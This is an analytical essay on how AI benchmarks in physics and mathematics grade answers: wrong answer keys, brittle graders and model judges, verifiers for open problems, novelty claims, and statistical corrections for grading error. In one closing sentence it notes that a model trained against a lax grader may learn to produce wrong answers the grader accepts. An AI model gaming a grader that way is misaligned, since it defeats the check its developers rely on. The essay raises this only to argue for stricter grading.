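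One wrong key from Humanity's Last Exam came from a slip in the last line. An observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at an angle of 135° to both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ_ij is the angle between stars i and j in the second view.

For two rays of light, the product of their energies and 1 − cos θ is the same for every observer. It follows that

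(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / ((1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄))

is also the same for both observers, because the energies cancel. For the first observer it is 1, since all the angles are equal. The requested ratio is therefore (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + 1/√2) = 2 − √2, which was the model's answer. The reviewer noted that the reference solution had the correct algebraic expression and then evaluated it wrongly.

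In another case, PRISM-Physics asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance, speed or timing data. The model replied that the information given was not enough to determine the answer. The answer key was 33 nanoseconds, so the model scored 0.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit team removed the 86 questions with benchmark errors, leaving 116 of the original 202. The model had about 96 correct answers before the removal and about 91 after it, so the whole increase comes from removing questions. This is reasonable if the removed questions were faulty, but it makes the choice of questions to examine very important.

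### What a review of rejected answers misses

For four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question from Humanity's Last Exam and PHYBench, and one at each question from the other two. The reviewers examined 250 questions in all and found the model clearly at fault on only 12. They did not examine the 252 questions with an accepted answer, so the audit could find false fails on these benchmarks but not false passes.

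The corrected sets still contain faulty questions that the model happened to pass. Suppose that 20 of the 116 remaining questions from Humanity's Last Exam are faulty and that GPT-5.6 Sol passes all of them. Removing them too would lower its score from 78.7% to 74.2%.

A few such cases are likely. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the models scored 8% to 20% on the faulty questions under the original wording and keys. Some of the answers marked correct were right, since a badly worded question can still have a correct key, but others may have matched a wrong key.

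The selection can also distort comparisons between models, because it removes faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed but keeps those that only its competitors failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol led by three points. That gap could be due to chance, but the selection would tend to favor GPT-5.6 Sol.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives better evidence. Specialists examined every question, whether or not the model had passed it, and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones instead of removing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader, so selection cannot explain the improvement. Repairs require judgement, however. One question about a model of magnetism left several assumptions unstated, and stating them raised the number of correct options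 from two to three.

The official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level problems, are not public. The reviewers derived their own reference answers for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers before any questions were corrected, whereas the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on the full set. Without the official key, it is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from errors in the key and how much from the grading. Ansari and colleagues also mention a separate revision by Anthropic, in which experts corrected 31 of the problem statements and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%.

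Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected questions and chose different labels for 56 of them (28.6%). A third reviewer settled each disagreement. In 34 of the 56 cases, the first two disagreed only over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In 13 cases from Humanity's Last Exam, they disagreed over whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. Even if all 13 were model errors, the model would be at fault in at most 21 of the 98 cases, so the main finding would stand.

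More troubling, the reviewers of these four benchmarks also saw a preliminary review written by an AI model. If that review was wrong, it could have misled both reviewers in the same way, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

### When models help to correct their own tests

Models were clearly useful in all of these audits. A model can work through hundreds of hard problems quickly, and Epoch AI's AI-assisted review found far more errors than Epoch had previously estimated. Models may also help identify unclear questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty wording, the models' average confidence in their answers to those questions rose by 2 to 11 points.

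In TheoPhysEval, the experts found the mistakes in their own solutions because of the answers from GPT-6 Astra, the model under test. Chandra and colleagues report that after the experts corrected these mistakes, the model's answer was right in every case.

This is strong evidence for the model's answers. The problems were unpublished and their values hard to guess, so the model is unlikely to have reached the corrected values by luck. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had redone their calculations without knowing the model's answers. Some experts had also used AI tools when they first solved their problems, which makes it more likely that a key and a model's answer share a mistake.

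When a model and the answer key share mistakes, correcting the key only where they disagree can make the score less accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, the key is wrong on 10, and the model is wrong on 10. On five questions, both give the same wrong answer. The model therefore matches the key on 90 questions, of which 85 are right and five are false passes. Reviewers then examine the ten mismatches and correct the five wrong keys among them. The score rises from 90% to 95%, although the model is right on only 90% of the questions.

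If the model and the key never shared a wrong answer, the same review would give the right score. The error in the score therefore depends on how often they make the same mistake. Different models often make the same mistakes, so asking a second model to review the key gives only partial protection. Reviewers who side with the model when in doubt add more bias, and if they always sided with it, every model used in this way would eventually score 100%.

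These problems don't refute the audits' main conclusion. On questions with long or unusual answers, a wrong key will seldom match a model's answer, so errors in the key mostly lower scores. CMT-Benchmark shows a large increase in scores even when experts examine everything. But a corrected score is still an estimate, and if people reviewed only the mismatches, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

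### Comparing text and comparing formulas

Even when the key is correct, the grader must still decide whether an answer equals it. The simplest method is string matching, which compares the characters, usually after removing spaces and standardising the notation. It is fast and works well for whole numbers, but it can reject a correct formula that is written differently from the key.

A PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key. PHYBench's grader counts the edits needed to turn one formula into the other and can give partial credit for a near match, but it gave this answer 0.

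The grader for PRISM-Physics made 48 such errors in the 74 rejections that the reviewers examined. One involved a problem about a diver who falls into water and slows down. The model's answer agreed with the key on all four parts, apart from differences in form such as e^(−bx/m) in place of e^(−(b/m)x). The grader rejected the answer, and the reviewer wrote, "The two responses are identical."

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PRISM-Physics rose from 13.0% to 94.6% after the audit. Removing the 26 faulty questions could by itself have raised it to only about 18%, so nearly all of the increase came from replacing the grader.

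Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested graders without human judgement by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If a grader rejected a rewritten answer, it had made an error. Four widely used graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of these were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases.

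With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation, rather than the mathematics, caused 93% of the failures. The grader might accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop at the end. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures don't show how many points a model would lose in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that graders based on fixed rules accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average. When such a grader accepts an answer, the answer is correct at least 99% of the time.

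A symbolic comparison treats the answers as mathematics instead of text. The program subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to 0. This works for the rope, because P/(3√6) − √6P/18 simplifies to 0. But the program first has to read both expressions correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a case where the SymPy library failed to match −4ni with −4in, which are equal, because the letters were in a different order and one answer used a different typeface for the imaginary unit i.

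Simplification can also fail on expressions that the program has read correctly. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide equality for every expression built from certain common functions, including the sine, the exponential and the absolute value, so two answers may be equal even if their difference doesn't simplify to 0. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) accepts an answer if the difference simplifies to 0, and otherwise has three models vote.

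### Comparing numbers

A grader can also put numbers into the key and the model's answer and compare the results. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, give an example from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The key is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and the model's answer is n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The expressions look different, but both give 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 for n = 1 to 5. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's working in this way while the model is writing it.

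Decimals are rarely exact, so the grader needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. One grader Xin tested allowed a relative difference of 10^(−4), or 0.01%. It rejected every whole-number answer that was off by 1 when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. With this tolerance, any whole number within about 62 million of 625243878951 would pass as the answer to the question about 1000 × 1000 matrices, and the fraction 25/94 would pass for c.

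*CoSineVerifier* (2025) uses an even looser rule, instructing a model judge to count two answers as equivalent if they agree after rounding to two decimal places. A judge following this rule would accept a(10,000), about 0.5027, as the limit of a(n).

No single tolerance suits every question. A whole number should match exactly, and a closed form can be checked to 20 or more digits. A value from a simulation or experiment may be reliable to only two digits, and a grader that requires more digits to match would then reject correct answers.

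Some developers combine graders. When the model described in *CWM* (2025) was trained, an answer counted as correct if either of two graders accepted it. This method accepts many correct answers that one grader would wrongly reject, but it also accepts every wrong answer that either grader accepts. For example, a pair that included the grader with the 0.01% tolerance would accept large whole numbers that are wrong by 1, however strict the other grader was.

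### Models as judges

A language model can read an answer in almost any form, including forms that a symbolic program cannot parse. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that OpenAI's o3 handled the cases on which SymPy had failed. Ansari and colleagues used a model judge for all their corrected scores.

Model judges make different mistakes from rule-based graders. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of the correct answers to MATH-500 problems and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judges have approved a reply consisting only of a colon. These results come mostly from models well behind those of late 2026, and accuracy varies greatly between judges.

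Ballon and colleagues compared two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, on the same answers. Omni-Judge is a small model that the creators of Omni-MATH trained to grade answers to its problems. A mathematician had already reviewed the 4,428 problems, edited 647 and set aside 247 that did not suit this kind of grading, such as requests for a proof.

The judges disagreed on 338 (about 8%) of GPT-5's answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. In 14 cases the problem or its key was faulty, and in the others Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise equal answers. Since the mathematicians looked only at disagreements, they could not find mistakes that both judges had made. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of five models, and Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading.

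A better judge cannot correct for errors in the answer key. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 · 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, which is every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but its reasoning made no sense.

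Neither judge reliably graded replies to questions that could not be answered. Of the problems set aside, 61 originally came with a picture. In 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it could not answer without the missing information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A model that guessed, or that had seen the original problem in training, could have scored better than one that correctly reported the missing information.

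### Turning formulas into numbers

When Chandra and colleagues replaced formulas with numbers, they also gave values for quantities that do not affect the answer. Otherwise, a model could have worked out from the list of values which variables belonged in the formula.

Converting a formula to a number makes the comparison simple, but a wrong formula can agree with the right one at a particular point, or differ from it there by less than the tolerance. Testing at more than one point helps. The question about axions asks for the rate at masses of 25 eV and 15 eV, which are above and below the frequency of 16.6 eV given in the question, so a formula that was right on only one side of that frequency would fail.

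Some answers are hard to convert. In the one problem GPT-6 Astra failed, the task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The team warns that this answer needs special attention in grading.

### Signs, normalisations and other conventions

Many disagreements about coefficients come from different conventions. The electron's anomalous magnetic moment is usually expanded in powers of α/π, which makes the second coefficient −0.328. Expanding in powers of α instead gives −0.0333, because the coefficient absorbs a factor of 1/π². Both values are correct, but a grader whose answer key lists one will reject the other.

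One CritPt problem is to find the ground-state energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes interacting spins on a lattice, with all coupling strengths equal to 1. Some physicists write each interaction term as a product of two Pauli matrices, and others as a product of two spin operators, each half a Pauli matrix, so the energies differ by a factor of four. The original problem did not specify the convention, so the expert who repaired it wrote out the full formula for the energy, including its sign.

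The grader marked GPT-5.6 Sol's answer to a Humanity's Last Exam question wrong because of its sign. The question was about a polymer, a long chain of n links, each of length ℓ, and the task was to find the force between the ends of the chain when they are a small distance x apart. The key was 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where E(0) is the chain's kinetic energy when its ends are together. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a longer formula and added that for very small x it becomes −3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²), where the minus sign means that the ends attract each other. The reviewer disagreed with the grader because the two formulas give the same strength and the force was already described as attractive in the question.

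The cause of such a mismatch depends on the question. If the question fixes the sign convention and the model ignores it, the model is wrong. If the question leaves the convention open and the answer depends on it, the question is ill-posed. If the model states its convention and its answer matches the key after conversion, the grader is at fault. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about which case applies.

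A benchmark can accept several conventions, but its key may then reject valid answers or accept wrong ones. After the final runs of TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they changed the key to accept the choices the models had made. This was fair to the models they tested, but the key could still reject a later model's answer that uses another valid convention. A key that accepts either sign also cannot detect a sign error. Defining the quantity in the question avoids both problems. For c, the question can ask for the limit of √n · (a(n) − 1/2), which leaves no choice of sign or scale.

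## What a benchmark should require before it records a pass

An unsolved problem has no reference answer, so a benchmark of unsolved problems needs some other basis for a pass. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, each problem has its own verifier, a program that tests whether a submission meets the problem's requirements. Epoch AI started the benchmark with a pilot set of 14 problems and expanded it to 50 on 31 July 2026.

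### A verifier, then a mathematician

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a two-stage procedure. When the verifier accepts a model's solution, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page, but it adds the problem to the headline count of solved problems only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution. It then retires the problem, since later models could look up the answer.

A mathematician has to confirm the solution because many verifiers provide evidence rather than proof. A program can confirm that particular whole numbers satisfy an equation, but it can't try every case when a problem asks for a construction that works for every n. For such a problem, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on values of n for which no construction is known and a brute-force search would take too long. Epoch AI regards success on these values as strong evidence that the algorithm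 works in general.

The real problem has no known solution to test the verifier on, so Epoch AI uses variants whose solutions are known. This shows that the verifier can accept a correct submission of a familiar kind, but it is weaker evidence that the verifier will accept correct submissions in an unfamiliar form or reject wrong ones that come close. A benchmark can test for near misses by changing one element of a known solution so that it is no longer correct, then confirming that the verifier rejects it.

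### Verifiers that proved unreliable

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

One task, in Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One*, was to write a program that recognises knots with unknotting number 1. A knot's unknotting number is the smallest number of times a strand must pass through another to turn the knot into a plain loop. The verifier ran the program on 300 diagrams, and the program had to classify all of them correctly within an hour. Epoch AI had warned that a collection of ad hoc methods might pass. A program that was right on 99.9% of such diagrams, with independent errors, would pass 74% of the time. A perfect algorithm that took 15 seconds per diagram would fail because it would need 75 minutes.

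The other problem asked for a surface of a particular type with at least eight singular points, meaning points where the surface is not smooth. Known examples have at most seven. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* offered three methods of construction, and Epoch AI originally wrote that software could verify the results of all three. In June 2026, it reported that the verifier could not yet handle the third method, and a month later it dropped the problem.

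In September, Epoch AI withdrew a coefficient question for a different reason. Littlewood–Richardson coefficients are whole numbers that describe how certain algebraic objects combine. Each depends on three partitions, which are lists of whole numbers in decreasing order. Multiplying every entry in the three lists by t turns the coefficient into a polynomial in t. For example, a coefficient of 2 becomes t + 1. King, Tollu and Toumazet conjectured that these polynomials never have a negative coefficient, and the task was to find one that does.

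The prompt in Epoch AI's *A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial* allowed lists of at most seven numbers with a sum of at most 30. In Epoch AI's *Stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, the problem's contributor, who expected the conjecture to be false, had suggested searching lists of up to 20 numbers. Epoch AI withdrew the problem because it was no longer confident enough that a counterexample small enough for the verifier exists. If the problem had stayed, a model that found a counterexample with 12 numbers would have failed, and every model would have failed if the conjecture is true.

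A benchmark should distinguish wrong answers from answers that could not be checked. The prompt in Epoch AI's *The Jones Unknot Conjecture* makes this possible by stating the verifier's limits. A knot diagram may have at most 100 crossings, and the verifier allows 900 seconds for any one computation and 1,800 seconds in total. If a submission runs out of time, the benchmark can log a timeout instead of a wrong answer.

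### Credit for people and models

We can be certain a result is correct even when its authorship is unclear. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced one with 668 rows, the smallest size with no known example until then. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. Nechita (2026) remarks in *New Hadamard matrices* that the post announcing the result basically is the mathematical object.

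Alpöge credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI and promised to revise the label if people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas. A day earlier, it had marked another problem, about the Mathieu group M₂₃, as solved by humans. One of that problem's solvers had said the boundary between human and AI reasoning was not clear.

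On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that must choose between human and AI, though its old policy counted them as human solutions. Because a policy change can reclassify the same result, a benchmark should record who did what along with the label.

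### The hypergraph problem, from solution to removal

The first problem in the collection that AI solved leads to a limit question. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some subsets of them, called edges. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one edge and, for any choice of edges, at most n points lie in exactly one of the chosen edges.

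For example, take three points and the edges {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Choosing one edge gives a count of 2. Choosing both also gives 2, because point 1 now lies in two chosen edges. So H(2) is at least 3.

Brian and Larson introduced H(n) in *Choosing between incompatible ideals* (2019) while studying infinite series. Their construction gives a lower bound k_n, which grows like 0.72 · n ln n, and they proved an upper bound that grows like n ln n. The ratio H(n)/(n ln n) therefore lies between about 0.72 and 1 for large n, but nobody knew whether it had a limit.

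To pass the benchmark, a model had to write an algorithm that beats k_n by a constant factor, which is less than finding the limit. The improvement had to be visible already at n = 15, where k_n is 43, so the algorithm had to produce at least 44 points there. An earlier version of Epoch AI's page for the problem gave Will Brian's estimates that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried it and that an expert would need one to three months.

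Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian confirmed it and said he had wondered whether such an approach might be possible, but it had seemed hard to work out. Geby Jaff obtained another solution soon afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

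Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, with four attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed all four times, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would do the same with probability 32%. Epoch AI did not check whether the successful models could also prove the general result, so their passes are evidence only of a working algorithm. GPT-5.4 Pro had also written a proof.

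*FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a formal version of about 6,300 lines, covers the lower bound. For each whole number t from 2 upwards, GPT-5.4 Pro's method gives

H(n) ≥ ((h_t − 1)/ln t) · n ln n − (a constant that depends on t) · n

where h_t = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. With t = 2 the factor in front of n ln n is 0.72, as before. With t = 1000 it is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as t grows. Brian and Larson's upper bound is

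H(n) < n ln n + γn + 1/2

where γ is again Euler's constant. Dividing both bounds by n ln n shows that the ratio tends to 1. The upper bound is not part of the Lean development, so the limit rests on several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The algorithm works for the tested values of n | Epoch AI's verifier |
| H(n) ≥ 1.04 · k_n for every n ≥ 15 | Lean proof |
| H(n)/(n ln n) eventually exceeds every number below 1 | Lean proof |
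| H(n) < n ln n + γn + 1/2 | Brian and Larson's published proof |
| H(n)/(n ln n) tends to 1 | The two preceding claims together |

Small cases would have been a poor guide to this limit. The formalised construction gives H(20) ≥ 65, and the upper bound gives H(20) ≤ 71, so the ratio at n = 20 is between 1.08 and 1.19. Although the result is sharp for large n, the construction falls one point short of Epoch AI's separate challenge to find a suitable hypergraph with 66 points for n = 20.

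On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it wasn't notable enough, and said that it wouldn't have been notable enough whatever the AI solution contained. The benchmark's lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old and to have been worked on by at least two independent teams. The removal doesn't affect the proof, but it does change what the solution shows about AI's ability to do important research.

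### Solutions that were already in print

The person who posed the hypergraph problem could tell that the solution was new. Nobody checked whether the results were new before a widely read announcement in October 2025. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the claim grew. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search and wrote that it had "solved" an Erdős problem by finding a solution published 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" in a post that he later deleted.

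Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers containing solutions, which was useful, but it had not solved the problems.

To catch the mistake, someone needed to compare the words "previously unsolved" with the model's output, which was a list of references. Checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake, since a published proof can be correct.

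A model can also write a proof itself without anyone realising that the result is already known. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto and Price announced a solution to Erdős problem 333 on Christmas morning in 2025. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. A team led by Google DeepMind later worked through 700 conjectures marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others in the literature.

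In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. A formal proof confirmed the logic, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao called the result new "to the best of our knowledge", which is about as strong a claim as a literature search can support, and mentioned that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

### Requirements for each kind of claim

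A benchmark can use the word "pass" for several different claims, and the evidence it needs depends on which one it is making:

| Claim | Least evidence for a pass | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a known value | A match with a reference answer that has two independent derivations | Full submission, versions of the key and grader, tolerance, tools, number of attempts |
| The model found a closed form for a constant known only numerically | Agreement to many more digits than a coincidence could explain, including digits hidden from the model | Digits matched, method behind the reference value, permitted functions, any proof |
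| The model found an asymptotic constant | Proved upper and lower bounds that meet | Exact statement, source and type of check for each bound |
| The result is new | A correct solution and a specialist's search that finds no earlier one | Date and extent of the search, nearest earlier results, human contribution |

When the value is known, the benchmark should test the grader as well as the answer key. If the question asks for the coefficient c of a(n), the grader should accept both 2/(3√(2π)) and the equivalent form √2/(3√π). It should reject 1/(2√(2π)), which comes from the symmetry argument, and 25/94, which is close but wrong. A pass then shows only that the final answer is correct, since the grader doesn't check the derivation.

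The log should include the version of the answer key, because keys change. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the date and number of corrections and links to the old version, so readers can tell which key a score is based on.

The number of attempts matters even when a verifier is very reliable. If each wrong submission has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, then at least one of a thousand different wrong submissions will pass with probability 63%. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and Epoch AI requires buyers to report every success. It should also require them to report the number of failures. In June 2026, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, which makes success rates harder to judge.

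When the closed form is unknown, a longer candidate formula needs to match more digits, as in an integer-relation search. Passing HorizonMath's 20-digit test is therefore strong evidence for a short formula but weaker evidence for a long one. Even a simple formula can agree for 40 digits and then fail, so the benchmark should record "matches to 20 digits" and change this to "proved" only when there is a proof.

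Establishing an asymptotic constant takes both an upper and a lower bound, because either one alone leaves other values possible. With only GPT-5.4 Pro's lower bound, we could conclude that H(n)/(n ln n) is eventually above 0.99, but not that it tends to 1. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture*, a web page on a different problem, has a suitable format for the log, with separate tables for upper and lower bounds and a reference for each entry.

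Both bounds must also concern the same quantity, which is easy to get wrong. The abstract of Brian and Larson's paper gives an upper bound for a related number, I(n). They show that I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1, so an upper bound for H(n) also gives one for I(n), but an upper bound for I(n) would not give one for H(n). The limit still holds because their proof bounds H(n) first, but someone who cited only the abstract would be supporting it with a bound on the wrong quantity. Because the inequality works in only one direction, the new lower bound for H(n) doesn't by itself improve the one for I(n).

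A benchmark should date any claim of novelty, because an older paper with the same result may turn up later. It should also log the closest earlier work. Nature reported that in the second batch of First Proof, several solutions to one problem reused phrases and notation from an earlier paper without citing it. The benchmark should record importance separately from novelty. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao has cautioned that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier Erdős problems, so decades without a solution don't show that a problem is hard.

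### Correcting a score for grader errors

A benchmark with thousands of answers can't have people check them all, but it can estimate how far grading errors distort the score. Suppose the grader passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is p, the reported pass rate is

r = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

With r = 0.80, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the true accuracy is 0.75/0.90, or about 83%. For 1,200 answers, the results would be:

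| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 950 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 190 |

About one fail in five is wrong, compared with one pass in 96, so a reviewer who wants to find errors quickly will start with the fails. But correcting only the wrong fails would raise the score to 84.2%, slightly above the true 83.3%, because the ten false passes would remain.

The formula gives a reliable accuracy only if the values of s and f are reliable. To measure them, the benchmark needs answers that it has established as right or wrong without using the grader. Rewriting reference answers in equivalent forms helps to estimate s. For f, the benchmark should use wrong answers that models have given, because made-up ones may be too easy to reject. If r were 0.98 with the same s and f, the formula would give an accuracy of 103%. Either the excess would be due to chance, or the grader would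 be behaving differently on these answers than on the ones used to test it.

A poor grader also magnifies random error, because the formula divides by s − f. In VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones, so s − f was 0.52. With that grader, an error of one percentage point in r becomes an error of almost two points in the estimated accuracy.

### Checking a random sample of passes

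Experts can also estimate the share of a benchmark's passes that are wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose they check 60 passes and find no errors. If 5% of all passes were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. They can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the passes are wrong. In general, if n checks find no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors.

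If the experts find one error among the 60 passes, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%. They should not replace that pass with another and report a sample with no errors.

The upper bound on the error rate applies to passes as a whole. If a tenth of the passes are for coefficient questions, a sample of 60 will contain about six of them, and finding no errors in those six only bounds the error rate for coefficient questions at 39%. To support a claim about coefficient questions, a benchmark needs a separate sample of those passes.

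Experts who use the same mistaken source as the answer key will approve the same wrong answers. They should derive each value without seeing the key or the model's answer, then compare all three.

### How much checking is worth paying for

Checking 60 numerical answers may take a few days if a computer can evaluate each quantity from its definition. Checking 60 research proofs at the pace of the First Proof referees would take about 90 working days. If the solver supplies a Lean proof, Comparator can check it automatically, and an expert only has to read the statement and its definitions.

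The harm from a false pass also varies. In the current FrontierMath, which has 338 problems, one false pass raises a model's score by 0.3 percentage points, which hardly matters if such errors are rare. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, a false pass would remove an unsolved problem from the benchmark and lead mathematicians to think they no longer need to work on it. Because passes there are so few and each matters so much, an expert should check every one rather than a sample.

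A day or two of the expert's time also adds relatively little to the total cost. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each Erdős problem GPT-6 Astra resolves in their benchmark costs about $10,000 in computing, including failed attempts.

Strictness matters even more when a developer uses the grader to train a model. Every false pass then rewards a wrong answer, and the model may learn to produce more wrong answers that the grader accepts. If a benchmark's maintainers cannot do enough checking for its purpose, they can still publish a weaker result, such as "accepted by the verifier, not yet confirmed", without adding it to the headline count.
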